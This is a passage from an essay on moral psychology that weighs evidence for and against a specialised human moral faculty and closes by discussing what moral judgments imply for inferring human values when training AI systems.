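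This does not refute a moral faculty, because one illness could damage both the faculty and the emotions. But if the patients' known emotional damage is enough to explain their unusual judgments, a damaged moral faculty adds nothing to the explanation. Researchers would need to compare them with patients who have equally blunted emotions but normal moral judgments. The psychopaths studied by Cima and colleagues may be such people. If so, it would be harder to attribute other patients' judgments to emotional damage, but this would not show that the psychopaths' surviving ability to judge is specifically moral.

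### Interfering with mind-reading

Researchers can also briefly disrupt activity in a small area of a healthy person's brain using transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies a magnetic pulse from outside the skull. One target is the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that people use when they think about other people's beliefs and intentions.

*Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Young, 2010) describes two experiments, one with stimulation before people made moral judgments and one with stimulation during them. In both, participants relied less on what the agent believed. The effect was most striking for failed attempts to do harm, such as when someone puts sugar in a friend's coffee thinking it is poison. Participants considered such acts less forbidden than when a different area was stimulated.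 The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told MIT News that the research went "beyond correlation to causation".

Later experiments passed a weak electric current through the same area. The review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* describes one by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in which participants blamed people less for failed attempts when the current ran in one direction and more for successful harms when it ran in the other. *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments* (Massaro, Durieux and colleagues, 2015) reports that stimulation can make people rely more on the beliefs of the person they are judging. But Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) note that the results do not entirely agree, since stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments of failed attempts and sometimes mainly judgments of accidents.

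These experiments show that a person's moral judgments can change because their mind-reading has changed. If the stimulation makes people take less notice of the woman's belief that the powder was poison, they will see less to condemn, even if they apply the same moral principles. Hauser and colleagues would expect this, because they think general-purpose systems describe the act before the moral faculty judges it, and so would anyone who thinks there is no moral faculty.

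*TMS affects moral judgment*, by Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), comes closer to a double dissociation. Disrupting part of the right prefrontal cortex made participants less willing to sacrifice one person for many in personal dilemmas, while disrupting the right temporoparietal junction made them less willing to do so in impersonal ones. This is evidence that different mechanisms contribute to different moral judgments. But people use both areas for much besides morality, so the researchers would have to compare moral tasks with nonmoral ones to show that either mechanism is specifically moral.

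### Brain scans

Brain scans show which areas become more active while people make moral judgments, but not whether people need those areas to make them. Scans can still suggest which areas might be necessary. For example, *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds more to pictures of assaults or abandoned children than to nonmoral pictures that are about equally emotional and social. This looks like a specifically moral response.

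But people use the same area for many other things. *How does morality work in the brain?* links it to emotion, following social norms, and combining others' intentions with the outcomes of their actions. Equally emotional pictures can still differ in how much they make viewers think about victims and culprits. A meta-analysis cited in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* found that the areas people use for moral thinking are a subset of those they use for empathy. Neuroscientists have so far found no area or network that serves moral judgment alone, as Greene and Young also conclude.

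Newer methods can detect patterns of brain activity spread across many areas. In 2023 Frederic Hopp and colleagues published scans of 64 people judging short descriptions of moral wrongs and of breaches of convention. The moral wrongs produced more activity in areas that people use to think about other minds. Different kinds of moral wrong, such as cruelty and disloyalty, also produced patterns that a computer could tell apart. This fits Haidt and Joseph's proposal of several moral modules, but it would also fit general-purpose systems that respond differently to different subjects. Few people would infer a separate faculty for chairs just because computers can tell from scans whether a person is looking at a chair or a house.

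A moral faculty might consist of a special way of combining ordinary information about causes, intentions and harm, without having a brain area of its own. Scans that only compare how active each area is could miss such a faculty. To find it, researchers would have to give people moral and nonmoral tasks that use the same information, and show that the brain combines it differently in the moral ones.

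### A faculty with several parts

In their reply to Prinz and Mallon, Hauser and colleagues argue that the older tests of patients measured the wrong thing. Researchers had given patients with frontal damage Kohlberg's interviews, which score people's reasons and not their judgments. They had given psychopaths only clear-cut moral and conventional transgressions, never dilemmas in which both options do harm. This complaint was fair in the mid-2000s, but Koenigs, Cima and their colleagues have since used such dilemmas, and neither team found the pattern in the table.

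Hauser and colleagues also suggest that the faculty may have separate parts, so patients who judge some dilemmas normally and others abnormally may have lost only one part. They call such evidence "an encouraging sign" that theories of moral judgment are becoming more refined. They can also accept the results from ventromedial patients, since they allow that emotion may shape the faculty's inputs.

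Each of these moves is reasonable, but together they leave the theory with few predictions about brain damage. If a patient's moral judgments are all normal, the damage has missed the faculty. If some are abnormal, it has hit part of the faculty. If her emotions or her mind-reading are abnormal too, the faculty may be intact but receiving bad information. And if nobody ever finds a deficit in moral judgment alone, the faculty's parts may be too spread out or too entangled with other systems for an injury to remove them alone, which Barrett and Kurzban have shown is possible for any specialised system. The single faculty that Hauser and colleagues first proposed was a riskier idea, because it implied that some patient could lose all moral judgment and keep every other ability.

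Linguists avoid this problem by saying what the parts of language are before they test patients. They have independent reasons to distinguish vowels from consonants, so they can learn from a patient who makes mistakes with only one of them. Moral grammarians could do the same with the action, intention and contact principles. They could predict that some patient will stop judging harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, but will still judge harmful actions worse than omissions, and harm through physical contact worse than harm without it. The same patient should still distinguish means from side effects outside morality, for instance in the story about the boat driver and the seaweed. If patients who lost the distinction in moral cases always lost it in nonmoral ones, that would be good evidence against a specifically moral principle.

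## Explanations from general-purpose mechanisms, and tests of them

Anyone who rejects a moral faculty still has to explain how people reach a moral judgment about a trolley story. Jesse Prinz, Joshua Greene and Fiery Cushman have each tried to explain this through abilities people also use outside morality.

### Sentiments about kinds of act

Prinz (2006), in *The emotional basis of moral judgments*, argues that emotions are in some sense both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment. On his account, a person first recognises an act as being of a certain kind, such as a killing or a rescue. This triggers any sentiment she has about such acts, and if she then feels anger or guilt, that emotion is her judgment that the act is wrong.

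In a trolley case, the same act both kills and rescues, so it evokes two conflicting sentiments. The sentiment against killing is usually stronger, but it weakens when the killing is atypical or hard to picture, so it is much stronger than the sentiment for rescue in Frank's case and weaker in Denise's. Ned's and Oscar's cases fall in between. Ned's is closer to Frank's because he intends the trolley to hit the man and the collision makes a violent image. Prinz suggests that people accept Oscar's act less often than Denise's because his story includes more detail about the victim.

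Researchers can test Prinz's broader claim, that feelings produce moral judgments, by changing people's feelings while keeping the act the same. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word such as "often". The participants judged moral offences more harshly if the description contained the word. A few even condemned a student named Dan, who had only tried to choose discussion topics that would interest everybody. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined about 50 studies of disgust unrelated to the act being judged in 2015, they found a very small average effect on moral judgment, which disappeared when they adjusted for unpublished null results. Prinz could reasonably reply that a stray feeling of disgust is not a sentiment about a kind of act, but that still leaves little experimental evidence that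 emotion is sufficient for a moral judgment.

Hauser, Young and Cushman reply in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy* that Prinz's sentiment appears to be the same thing as their moral faculty, since both take in a description of an act and produce a verdict on it. The two sides agree on that much, but Prinz thinks people learn their sentiments and attach them to ordinary categories, whereas Hauser and colleagues think the faculty applies principles of its own.

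### An alarm and a calculation

According to Greene's dual-process theory, Frank's case sets off two processes. The thought of shoving the man triggers an automatic emotional response against harming him. In a more deliberate process, people compare five deaths with one, which favours the shove. Greene proposed that the emotion works like an alarm that simply forbids the act, not like a currency that people could weigh against the lives saved.

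Greene first thought that "personal" harms set off the alarm. He later replaced this loose category with personal force, meaning force from the agent's own muscles, and he and his colleagues suggested that people have a system that checks their own plans for harmful steps. Frank's plan contains such a step and requires personal force, so the alarm is strong. Ned's plan also contains one, but he only throws a switch, so the alarm is weaker. Denise's and Oscar's plans contain no harmful step, so people's judgments follow the calculation.

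Greene claims both that automatic processes produce "deontological" judgments, such as that Frank must not push, and that controlled reasoning produces "utilitarian" judgments, such as that he may. *On the Wrong Track* points out that either claim could be true without the other. It is also unclear how many exceptions the theory allows.

The second claim is less well supported. Early evidence for it came from response times, but Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, conceded that critics had overturned his interpretation of those data. Several later studies found that people who accept the sacrifice are no slower than people who reject it. Greene now accepts that neither response reliably comes first. He still holds that distinct processes produce them and that one is more emotional, mainly because brain damage can shift people's answers in either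 direction. The effects of brain damage are evidence for more than one process, but people may not need much deliberation to see that the sacrifice saves more lives.

Another criticism is that someone who says Frank should not push may be following a rule against killing, or may prefer not to interfere in anything. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues separate these possibilities by also using dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action and dilemmas in which the harm exceeds the benefit. Dale and Gawronski write in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected Greene's theory on empirical grounds.

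### Learned aversions and forecasts

Cushman (2013) keeps the two systems but thinks "emotional" and "rational" describe them poorly. Counting lives can't be free of emotion, because someone who didn't care whether the five lived would have no reason to count them. Cushman instead borrows a distinction from research on how animals and machines learn. A "model-based" system forecasts what an act will lead to and evaluates the outcome. A "model-free" system stores a value for the act itself, based on how well it has turned out before, and keeps no record of why. People who flick a light switch during a power cut act on a stored value, even though they know the light won't come on.

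A simple model-free learner updates the value of an act like this:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose that hitting someone always brings a punishment worth −10, and that the learning rate is 0.2. If the learned value of hitting starts at zero, it falls to −2 after one punishment, about −6.7 after five and about −8.9 after ten. The learner then avoids hitting people even when it would do some good. In Frank's case, a stored aversion to violent shoves competes with a forecast that four more people will survive.

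In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform pretend harms, such as smashing a realistic baby doll against a table. Although the participants knew that nobody would be hurt, their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else perform these actions or made similar harmless movements themselves. An aversion to the act itself, rather than to its expected outcome, would explain this.

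Cushman can also explain why it matters whether a harm is a means. Ned's plan requires him to choose "make the trolley hit the man" as a step, while Oscar's does not, and people can have a learned aversion to choosing a step like that.

| Case (share who accepted it) | Prinz | Greene | Cushman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise (89%) | Untypical killing, faint image | No harmful step in the plan | Little aversion to throwing a switch |
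| Oscar (72%) | Untypical killing, but more attention on the victim | Same as Denise | Same as Denise |
| Ned (56%) | Intended killing, violent image | Harmful step, but no personal force | Aversion to choosing harm as a step |
| Frank (11%) | Typical killing, vivid image | Harmful step with personal force | Aversion to the step and to the shove |

Greene's and Cushman's theories do not readily explain the 17-point gap between Denise and Oscar. Mikhail's moral grammar doesn't either, so the gap does not favour either side. Cushman's account is also vague about which acts have stored values. Hardly anyone has been punished for pushing a man off a bridge, so people must be extending an aversion from other acts. Unless researchers specify in advance how people group acts, the theory could fit many different patterns of judgment.

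### Two proponents of the analogy test it

Cushman and Liane Young helped Hauser develop the linguistic analogy, and the three called for a search for nonmoral counterparts of its principles. Cushman and Young later carried out that search, with guidance from Hauser, in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations* (2011). They concluded that two of the three principles come from outside morality.

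Researchers have compared two models. In the "basic" model, a moral mechanism contains a rule about means and side effects. In the "derived" model, that distinction affects how people think about causes and intentions in general, and moral judgment needs only a simple rule, such as that it is wrong to cause harm intentionally.

Moral disapproval can influence people's answers about who caused or intended a death. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, people thought a driver had done more to cause a crash if he was speeding home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present. Asking people about cause and intention in trolley stories would therefore not have been enough, so Cushman and Young also wrote nonmoral versions of their stories. In one moral story, Ed is rushing five sick people to hospital, and a cord hanging from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. In another, Jack is on the same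 errand and doesn't slow down to let a falling climber grab the cord. In the nonmoral versions, both men are driving to the theatre, and a rock takes the climber's place.

Twenty people rated the moral stories and another twenty the nonmoral ones. Each group read 18 matched pairs, six for each distinction, and rated on seven-point scales how much the agent had caused the outcome, how much he had intended it, and whether he had acted permissibly. The table gives the average gap between the two stories in a pair.

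| Comparison | Permissibility, moral stories | Cause, nonmoral stories | Intention, nonmoral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and omission | 0.84 | 1.99 | 0.69 |
| Means and side effect | 0.65 | −0.05 | 1.15 |
| Contact and no contact | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The gaps of 0.15 or less were not statistically significant. People thought Ed had done more than Jack to make the rock fall, although neither had done anything wrong. They also thought an agent had intended an event more when it was a means to his goal than when it was a side effect, even if nobody was harmed. Touching an object made no reliable difference to ratings of causation or intention, so the contact principle must have another source, which Cushman and Young suggest is emotion.

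These results show that two of the distinctions exist outside morality, but not that they affect moral judgments through ratings of cause and intention. Researchers usually check such a route with mediation analysis, which here would mean testing whether the gap between means and side effects in moral ratings shrinks when ratings of intention are statistically held constant. Cushman and Young could not rely on this method because moral judgments themselves change ratings of cause and intention, as in Alicke's study. Even without that problem, an unmeasured factor, such as how vividly people picture the story, could influence both moral ratings and ratings of intention and make one appear to explain the other.

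So in their second experiment they changed the stories instead. They had 500 people read about selfish harms, such as a burglar who escapes a policeman by knocking a barrel into a bystander. In different versions, the burglar harmed the bystander deliberately, tried to and failed, or caused the harm by accident. In failed attempts, people rated harm as a means 0.67 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than harm as a side effect, but in accidents the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. Actions and omissions showed the opposite pattern, with people rating actions 0.32 points worse than omissions in accidents but not in failed attempts, where nobody had caused any harm.

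This fits the derived model, but it is weaker evidence against a moral grammar than it looks. A burglar who hits somebody by accident is not using the harm as a means, so the harm would not count as wrong under Mikhail's rules either. The experiment shows that the means/side-effect distinction depends on intention, which is consistent with both models.

The third experiment relied on the fact that people consider causation more when they decide on punishment than when they judge how wrong an act is. If causation explains the difference between actions and omissions, that difference should be larger for punishment. It was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness, while the other two distinctions were not reliably larger for punishment. Cushman and Young note, however, that American law also punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions, so participants may have been following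 the law.

None of the experiments measures how much of the moral effect passes through cause or intention. The most important evidence is still the nonmoral stories, which only 20 people rated. That was enough to detect large gaps, but not to rule out small effects of physical contact. The results do show that a moral grammar doesn't need its own distinction between means and side effects if people already draw one when they think about nonmoral events, such as those involving rocks. Cushman and Greene (2011) conclude that the content of people's principles comes from their judgments, not the other way round. Philosophers and lawyers could have noticed a pattern in ordinary thinking about intentions and restated it as a moral rule.

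### A specialised system for moral trade-offs

The best recent evidence for specialisation comes from research on moral trade-offs rather than double effect. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that in trolley cases, people must choose between two extremes. In ordinary life, people can often compromise; someone whose brother and neighbour both need food can give each of them some.

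Guzmán and colleagues propose that evolution produced a three-part system for making such compromises. One part weighs the conflicting values and ranks every imaginable outcome by how right it is. Another identifies which outcomes are available. The third selects the highest-ranked available outcome, and the person simply feels that it is right.

To test this, they asked 1,745 American adults about a war that country A is certain to win. A can fight only the enemy's army, in which case many soldiers will die, or it can bomb civilians to make the enemy surrender sooner. It can also do some of each. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right in 21 scenarios, which differed in how many people were at risk and how many soldiers each civilian death would save. Everyone went through the scenarios twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were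 conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

The average answers fitted a fairly simple formula. If *c* is the number of civilians spared, in millions, and *s* the number of soldiers saved, then the rightness of an outcome is roughly √(*wc*) + √((1 − *w*)*s*), where *w* is the weight given to civilians. The estimated weight was 0.61 when neither group was willing and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. With three million civilians and six million soldiers at risk, the formula ranks the options like this:

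| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Rightness, neither willing | Rightness, soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2 million | 2 million | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| 1 million | 4 million | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| 0 | 6 million | 1.53 | 1.10 |

The best option is a compromise in both versions, but the compromise spares more civilians if the soldiers chose to fight. In the experiment, 71 percent of participants compromised at least once. In the version where neither group was willing, 85 percent of those who compromised did so at least three times, too often for accidental clicks to explain.

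Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's answers were consistent, using a test from economics called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Suppose someone facing the options in the table spares no civilians and saves six million soldiers, when she could have spared one million civilians and saved four million soldiers. In another scenario, with two million civilians and seven million soldiers at risk, she spares one million civilians and saves three million soldiers, when she could have spared no civilians and saved all seven million soldiers. These choices contradict each other if it is better to save more people. Someone who prefers saving six million soldiers to saving one million civilians and four million soldiers should also prefer saving seven million soldiers to saving one million civilians and three million soldiers. Each such contradiction counts as a violation,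 and a participant could make up to 152 of them in 21 scenarios.

When neither group was willing, 71 percent of participants made no violations. Among those who had chosen compromises, 59 percent made none and 92 percent made seven or fewer. Simulated participants who answered at random made a median of 61, and those whose answers followed only real people's average response to the number of soldiers saved made a median of 45. So individual people were applying some stable standard of their own. Most also changed their answers when the soldiers' or civilians' willingness changed, and usually remained consistent within each version.

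These results are hard to explain with an emotional alarm that forbids killing civilians. Greene (2023) replied in a letter that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the main issue was why the compromises are so consistent, which they argued no version of his theory explains. A later version, in which people combine their aversion with a calculation of benefits, does not specify how many civilians they should be willing to sacrifice. This criticism is fair, though Greene could add a rule for combining aversion and benefits.

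But the consistency test doesn't show that the system is specialised for morality. Guzmán and colleagues' own mathematics implies that anyone who ranks outcomes in a stable, well-behaved way and picks the best available one will pass, whatever the outcomes are. Economists developed the test for people's choices between ordinary goods. In 2001, William Harbaugh and colleagues reported that eleven-year-olds choosing between bundles of crisps and fruit juice were about as consistent as adults. A general valuation system that people use for snacks could therefore also pass the test on the war dilemmas, and Guzmán and colleagues did not test one as a rival. *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?* (Greene, 2018) cites several studies in which people seem to use the same mental resources to evaluate moral and nonmoral options.

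The test may not even rule out deliberate reasoning. Guzmán and colleagues argue that a person who reasoned through the scenarios would have to remember up to 435 comparisons to avoid contradicting herself. But she could follow a simple rule, such as always sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. This is like always spending half one's money on each of two goods, which never violates the axiom and doesn't require remembering earlier choices. (Rounding the options to whole millions might cause an occasional violation.) On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, so they didn't all follow this rule. But a person could also consistently apply a rule like "save a larger share when the exchange is better" without a good memory.

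Cosmides, Guzmán and Tooby (2018) argue for specialisation on more general grounds in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*. They claim that a general-purpose system could not work out which of the acts available today will leave a person with the most descendants, so evolution must have supplied programs for particular kinds of social problem. However, a general-purpose learner does not have to predict how many descendants it will have. Evolution could have given people a few goals, such as avoiding pain and being liked, and left them to learn how to achieve them. A better test of specialisation would be to give people the same 21 sets of options with crops and machinery in place of civilians and soldiers. If people were much less consistent about machinery than about lives, that would be evidence for a specialised moral system.

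### An innate system for norms?

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people are born with mechanisms for learning and enforcing norms, while culture supplies most of the norms themselves. One mechanism picks up the group's rules from what people do and whom they punish, and stores them. Another compares behaviour with the stored rules and motivates people to obey them and to punish others for breaches, even when they gain nothing by it. In support, they point out that every known society has norms, that people everywhere punish those who break them, and that children reliably learn the norms around them.

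Cecilia Heyes accepts that normative behaviour is universal, but divides it into complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. She thinks people inherit general-purpose processes, and these can explain compliance, which often requires only habits and a liking for approval. They can also explain how enforcement starts, since a child who copies her father's anger at queue-jumpers will punish them without having a system for norms. Only commentary requires ideas such as "ought" and "allowed", which Heyes thinks children learn through conversation.

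In experiments that Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues published in 2008, three-year-olds protested when a puppet played a newly invented game the wrong way. Sripada and Stich's theory predicts this, because it implies that children are ready to treat what an adult demonstrates as a rule. But three-year-olds have also heard adults correct people many times, so they may have learned to respond this way. A more informative test would compare children whose parents talk a lot about rules with children whose parents rarely do. The second group should be slower to understand rules as rules if Heyes is right. If the system is innate, the two groups should reach that understanding at more similar ages.

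If Sripada and Stich are right, people have an innate, specialised system for handling rules in general, and Prinz's account of morality is incomplete. But that system is not a moral faculty, because people would use it for rules about table manners as well as rules about murder.

### Do moral judgments have anything in common?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley dispute an assumption behind the search for a moral faculty, that moral judgments form a unified category. They considered six features that all moral judgments, and no others, might share: their content, how it feels to make them, their force, their form, their function, and the brain mechanisms that produce them. None of the six unified moral judgments. Not all moral judgments are about harm, for example, and not all come with anger. In a comparable case, psychologists stopped looking for one explanation of both remembering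 how to ride a bicycle and remembering a wedding after finding that the two depend on different systems.

If they are right, findings about trolley cases may not apply to judgments about lying or incest. Looking for a single moral faculty would also be a mistake, though there could still be several specialised systems, as Haidt and Joseph suppose.

Kurt Gray thinks moral judgments do have a common core. He proposes that people compare acts with a template in which an agent intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The closer an act is to the template, the more immoral it seems. *The prototype model of blame* cites evidence that people most reliably classify acts close to the template, such as murder, as immoral. Gray expects people to perceive a victim even when an act has no obvious one. In 2014, he and his colleagues found that people who had to answer quickly saw more victims in supposedly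 harmless wrongs than people who could take their time. This fits the interviews about Julie and Mark, in which every student who disapproved doubted that the siblings would be unharmed.

However, people may perceive a victim because they already consider the act wrong, just as they blamed the driver with the cocaine more for the crash. Gray's theory also becomes hard to refute if damage to a soul or to society's purity counts as harm. And the template does not always determine the verdict. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes experiments in which a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as a million dollars, to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking. Many participants thought the person could take the offer if the money was enough to compensate the neighbour. They were more willing to allow it if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed. The agent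 and the victim are the same whatever the sum, so people must also be considering what the two would have agreed to if they could have bargained. A model based on such imagined agreements explained key features of participants' answers that models based only on rules or only on benefits could not.

Gray's template would not be evidence for a moral faculty even if it fitted every moral judgment. People can recognise agents, intentions, causes and suffering with general-purpose abilities, and then learn to condemn the combination. Moral judgments could therefore all fit the template without a specialised mechanism to produce them.

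### Awkward findings for each side

Defenders of a moral grammar have to explain why people distinguish means from side effects even when only a rock is at stake. They can do so by reducing the grammar to a few simple rules, such as one against intentional harm, and leaving the rest to general-purpose thinking. But the rules seemed impossible for children to learn because they were complex, and parents can and do tell their children something as simple as not to hurt people on purpose.

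The war dilemma is another problem for Mikhail's rules. Bombing civilians to force a surrender uses their deaths as a means, which the doctrine of double effect forbids however many soldiers it would save. Yet when neither group was willing, only 14 percent of participants consistently refused to sacrifice any civilians across the 21 scenarios. Some of the others may have chosen the least bad option without thinking it permissible, but Mikhail's rules give no reason to sacrifice an intermediate number of civilians.

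Opponents of a moral faculty also face difficulties. Prinz must explain why patients with severely blunted emotions still condemn abandoning a baby for convenience, and Greene why compromises are so consistent. Physical contact makes a harm seem worse, but Cushman and Young found no sign that contact changes how people think about causes or intentions outside morality. Emotion is a plausible explanation for the effect of contact, though they did not test it.

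Cushman and Young's model has more difficulty explaining Abarbanell and Hauser's interviews with rural Maya farmers, who saw harmful actions as more causal than omissions but not as worse. The model therefore needs a further step, in which people decide how much causing a harm counts against someone, and ordinary causal reasoning does not supply that step.

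## What moral judgments can reveal about human values

Psychologists use moral judgments as clues to the mechanisms that produce them. It is harder to infer from these judgments what people value, because a judgment depends both on what a person cares about and on the mental process that turns those concerns into a verdict, and an observer sees only the verdict. A woman who says it is wrong for Frank to shove the man may care about the man's right not to be used. Or she may care only about how many people survive, but recoil from the shove so strongly that she condemns an act her own values favour. We can't infer her values from her verdict without knowing the process, or the process without knowing her values, just as we can't work out one of two numbers from their sum without knowing the other.

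### Values and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a pair of things. A reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A planner turns the reward function into choices, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

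planner(reward function) = policy

Even an observer who knows a person's whole policy can't work out the person's reward function from it, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that policy. One such planner produces that policy whatever reward function it is given.

Giving a verdict is an action too, so the result also covers moral judgments. If a person accepts Denise's act and rejects Frank's, at least these three explanations fit:

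| Explanation | What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | Giving exactly these answers | Always picks what they value most |
| Perfectly perverse chooser | Giving any answers but these | Always picks what they value least |
| Chooser who values nothing | Nothing | Gives these answers whatever is at stake |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of the perfect chooser. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges probably likes apples more than oranges, but the purchases fit equally well with valuing only that exact sequence.

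Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inferring values from behaviour. Observers cannot tell from behaviour whether a person has a given reward function or one with every number doubled, but this is harmless because the same actions are best under both. Other ambiguities disappear when researchers observe the person in more kinds of situation. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can cause harm, and more observation does not remove it. They cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how bad it can get. Whatever an AI system does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

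### Why simplicity doesn't help

The absurd explanations here are among the simplest, so scientists can't dismiss them in the usual way, by pointing to simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three in the table consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, which puts them close to the minimum. Any sensible explanation can also be turned into an absurd one of almost the same length by reversing all the person's values and having the planner aim for the worst instead of the best. The two reversals cancel out, so the policy stays the same.

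A sensible explanation probably has to be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to separate people's values from their mistakes. In one experiment on "anchoring", the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to specify how much of each price was bias, and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under a common version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's starting probability. An explanation 20 bits longer than its rival would start about a million times less probable, and no observation could make up the difference, since both explanations predict the same behaviour.

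The argument has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple way to decide. But the evil twin doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person values something or its opposite.

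Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. They compare this to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People evidently make such assumptions about each other, because they often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

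This inference has the same form as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and a similar limit. It may show that people have prior expectations when they try to understand one another, such as that others mostly try to get what they want. But that expectation could be part of the ordinary ability to infer what others think and want, and need not be moral.

### What a moral faculty would contribute

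A moral faculty would suggest a fairly natural normative assumption. Suppose psychologists established that everyone's judgments come from something like Mikhail's rules, and that tiredness, mood and vivid wording only interfere with how people apply them. A value learner could then try to learn the rules, which would be people's moral competence, and remove the effects of the other factors as performance errors.

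This argument combines two literatures but appears in neither. Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss moral faculties, and both Mallon and Hauser et al. were writing about psychology, not about how to train AI systems. The argument also depends on the premise that people value what their moral faculty's principles protect, and psychology can't provide that premise.

Even if people have an innate moral faculty, it could be difficult to separate competence from performance in their ordinary moral judgments. Hauser and colleagues used artificial dilemmas partly for this reason, because people have often already made up their minds about real issues. Developers who want an AI system to handle real issues would be working with judgments in which competence and performance are harder to separate.

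If several general-purpose mechanisms produce moral judgments together, it is much less clear what to count as error. People judge a harm more severely when it involves physical contact, and some reject this influence once they notice it, so one could call it a bias. Others might endorse it because they think killing someone with your own hands is worse than killing them by throwing a switch. Experiments can show how much contact changes people's judgments and whether it does so through emotion, but not whether it ought to count. A developer who filters out this influence, or leaves it in, is therefore making a moral choice.

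Mallon's question about favouritism toward relatives raises the same problem. If evolution built this favouritism into the mechanism behind people's judgments, it is part of what he calls computational competence, or what the mechanism does when it works properly. But it might not be part of domain competence, which is people's grasp of morality. Mallon points out that a psychologist who tests the mechanism only on stories about strangers fails to describe the favouritism, which is still part of the mechanism.

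Suppose the mechanism behind a father's moral judgments gives his daughter's death as much weight as the deaths of ten strangers. A system trained only on his judgments about strangers would learn to count every life equally, while one also trained on his judgments about his daughter would learn to count her life as ten. Most people would want the second system to help him look after his family, but the first to help him if he dispatched ambulances. That extra weight can be one of a parent's values but a bias in a public official, and we could not determine from any discovery about the mechanism which role the system should serve.

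### The two models as a learning problem

The two toy models of trolley judgments illustrate this for a system that learns from verdicts. Model A never permits using harm as a means, while Model B permits it if it saves a net total of more than six lives. Both give the usual verdicts in the Denise, Oscar, Frank and Ned cases.

A learner that starts out undecided between the models will still be undecided after training on those four verdicts. If asked whether Frank may shove one man to save 1,000 people, it should give each answer a probability of one half. Many systems would not express this uncertainty. If a developer trained ten copies from different random starting points, they might agree on all the training cases, but some might confidently allow the shove to save 1,000 people while others confidently forbid it.

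A few well-chosen questions would help a great deal in distinguishing Model A from Model B. Suppose people give the verdict their own rule implies 90% of the time. If one person answers that the shove is permissible with 1,000 lives at stake, the odds of Model B over Model A would rise ninefold. A second such answer from the same person about a similar case, if independent of the first, would bring the total increase to 81-fold.

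Suppose Ann and Beth both fit Model B. Ann believes, after careful thought, that using somebody as a means is as bad as six extra deaths. Beth believes that only the number of deaths matters, but a feeling she can't shake off affects her verdicts by exactly the same amount. They would answer every trolley question identically, so verdicts alone can't distinguish them, though other evidence might. But if five people were on the track, an adviser who served Ann's values would tell her not to shove the man, while an adviser who served Beth's would tell her to shove him.

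| Added data | What the data could help settle | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| The same four cases, judged by more people | How common each verdict is | Which model fits |
| The footbridge case with 8, 50 and 1,000 lives | Which model fits | Whether the penalty is a value or an error |
| The same case in different words or a different order | Whether something trivial affects the verdict | Which of two conflicting verdicts to trust |
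| Verdicts after reflection, with reasons | Which influences the person disowns | Whether reflection improves the verdict |
| Which acts a person considers similar | How to extend verdicts to new acts | Whether the person would endorse the extension |

Ann and Beth would probably give different answers if someone explained the effect to them and asked whether they wanted to keep it. But to use those answers, a developer has to assume that what people say on reflection is closer to their values than what they say at first. This is a normative assumption, though a reasonable one that many people would accept.

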